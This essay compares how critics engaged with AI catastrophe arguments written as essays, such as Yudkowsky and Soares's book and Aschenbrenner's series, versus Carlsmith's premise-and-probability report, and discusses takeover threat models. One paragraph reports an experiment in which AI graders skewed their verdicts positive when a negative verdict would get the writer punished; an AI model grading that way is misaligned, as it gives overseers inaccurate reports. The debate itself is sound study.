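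Buck Shlegeris, a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wasn't sure which argument they were making. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he sets out one version, which is that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence in a world like today's, that the world will still be much like today's when somebody does, and that everyone will therefore die. He says he took this to be their argument when he worked with them, and used to make it himself. He now thinks they don't intend it, because they don't want to claim that weaker AI will change the world very little. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response, also starts with its author's own statement of their core argument.

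The sharpest dispute was over whether Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says it does, because if AI improves more steadily, researchers can learn from weaker systems and get more than one try. By her count, Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea two sentences in their introduction. Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of her review, that his arguments don't depend on it.

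Max Harms then criticised Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In her reply, Collier conceded that she had used the most extreme version of the idea and that her wording wasn't accurate. She maintained a narrower claim, that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. Carlsmith had listed feasibility as his first premise, so nobody had to argue about whether it was one.

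Other reviewers found the same weak point. Kraus doesn't see why there should be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. The Argument's reviewer thought the weakest part was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Three years earlier, Christiano had objected to Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps. Four critics therefore identified much the same weak step without numbered premises or credences. Their agreement is less impressive than four independent findings would be, because people in this field read one another's work.

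Collier also challenged a factual claim. Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimistic researchers to alchemists proclaiming grand philosophical principles. She answers that early modern alchemists wrote painfully specific instructions, and that Newton's alchemy reads much like his physics. Checking a claim like this requires a precise statement of it and a reader who knows the history, and attaching a probability wouldn't help.

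Some reviewers objected to the way Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complains of "unexamined premises" and of a definition of intelligence that already contains the conclusion. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Bentham's Bulldog says that Yudkowsky and Soares use metaphors and parables instead of arguments, for example by leaning on how evolution shaped human desires while mostly not discussing how training an AI differs from evolution. He devised the five stages behind his 2.6% estimate himself, so Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have to defend them.

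A reviewer who singles out one premise can also say what evidence would bear on it. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, says that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. A later note describes an Anthropic experiment as a hint that this might be starting to happen. AI models grading transcripts gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative verdict would get the writer "punished", but only 3% of the time when a positive verdict would. The models may only have been imitating how a kind person would act, so this is modest evidence of wanting. To the reviewer's credit, the note reports a result that counts against the review.

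Critics and defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* even disagreed about how strong its conclusion was. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the book, suggests that it's hard to be more than 90% confident that everything that would have to go right will, which leaves at least a 10% chance that racing to build superintelligence ends in ruin. Will MacAskill answered that the book isn't arguing for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he hadn't been arguing against one. Someone persuaded of the 10% has good reason to be alarmed, but not yet to believe the book's title. This misunderstanding would have been much less likely if Yudkowsky and Soares had given a probability.

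### One author in two formats

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in both formats. As a reviewer in 2021, he estimated a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and put the overall risk at 0.5%. In June 2024, after working on alignment at OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

Critics can check much of Aschenbrenner's series. He estimates that the computing power used for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add another half, so effective computation grows about tenfold a year. A critic who thinks algorithms improve only half as fast can calculate that a tenfold gain would take 16 months instead of 12. But Aschenbrenner translates computation into ability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and nobody can recalculate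 those comparisons.

His dates are also easier to test than his probabilities were. Readers can already judge his prediction that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, but they can infer almost nothing from his 25% for 2070 about what should have happened by now.

The 2021 review is much more useful for finding out what he thinks about catastrophe. In the essays, he says that controlling AI much smarter than humans is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that things could easily go wrong if AI improves very fast. He doesn't split the danger into premises with probabilities, and although his view on timing has changed a lot, he doesn't compare it with his earlier figures. If he had become certain that APS systems were feasible and kept his other five figures, his overall estimate would have risen to about 2%. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so his 20% for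 disempowerment has probably changed too, and readers of the essays can't tell by how much.

### The case for essays

Unlike Carlsmith's report in 2021, the book reached critics whom no foundation had invited. Reason is a libertarian magazine, and Lawfare, which published Kraus's review, covers law and national security. An essay that attracts more readers can attract more kinds of objection, which is an advantage for scrutiny.

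Essayists can also describe a whole way of seeing the problem. If Bensinger is right that people reach their conclusions by combining many small pieces of evidence, a list of five premises will leave out much of what persuades them. Christiano takes this possibility seriously and compares Yudkowsky's intuitions to a mathematician's sense that a theorem is true, which might come from years of proving similar theorems. But when two mathematicians have opposite intuitions, they settle it with a proof. Christiano says that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from observing the world instead, they should help him make better predictions than people who don't share them. Readers of an essay may see the problem as its author does and still have no way of knowing whether the author is right.

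An essayist can also make a plain claim and stand by it. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes MIRI's view that the public is tired of carefully hedged messages and might act on a clear one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim that would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence using anything like current methods and people survived, whereas no single event could prove Carlsmith's 5% estimate wrong.

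But their claim is conditional, so readers can't tell from it how likely disaster is. The reviewer for The Argument accepts that everyone would die if anyone built the kind of AI they describe, but bets that nobody will succeed in building it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say what people should do, which Carlsmith left out of his report. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from a very specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. Because Yudkowsky and Soares stated the proposal plainly, she could work backwards from it to the beliefs it depends on.

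### Format, author and audience

These cases can't show how much the format itself mattered. Carlsmith's reviewers located their disagreements premise by premise partly because Open Philanthropy asked them to on its review form. Someone could have sent readers of *AGI Ruin* a similar form with a question about every numbered point. Christiano is an expert who had argued with Yudkowsky for years, so his precision may come more from that background than from the list. The book's reviewers were writing for magazines and blogs, and some of their complaints are about material left out to keep the book readable.

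Carlsmith's first reviewers also responded earlier, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2025, the book's reviewers could point to chatbots with hundreds of millions of users and draw on years of earlier arguments.

Bensinger's post comes closest to a fair comparison, because he and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute and defended much the same conclusion within a year of each other. But Bensinger added supporting claims, changed the emphasis for philosophers and attracted different commenters. Aschenbrenner's two works are less comparable, because he wrote them three years apart and mostly about different questions.

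Nobody involved in the four cases tested the format directly, but there is some related evidence from teaching. Simon Cullen and colleagues reported in 2018 that students who practised diagramming arguments in a university seminar improved more on a standard reasoning test than students who hadn't taken the seminar. This suggests that taking arguments apart improves reasoning, but the students made the diagrams themselves. Readers of Carlsmith's report get an argument he has already taken apart, so they may learn less from it than Kraus did from rebuilding one.

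A direct test would need the same argument in three versions of equal length: an essay, a list of premises, and a list of premises with probabilities. Researchers could plant the same few errors in each, randomly assign knowledgeable readers to one version, and count how many errors they found and how many readers could name the step they rejected. Comparing the two lists would show what the probabilities add, which matters because Christiano and Bensinger's commenters were able to scrutinise so much without them.
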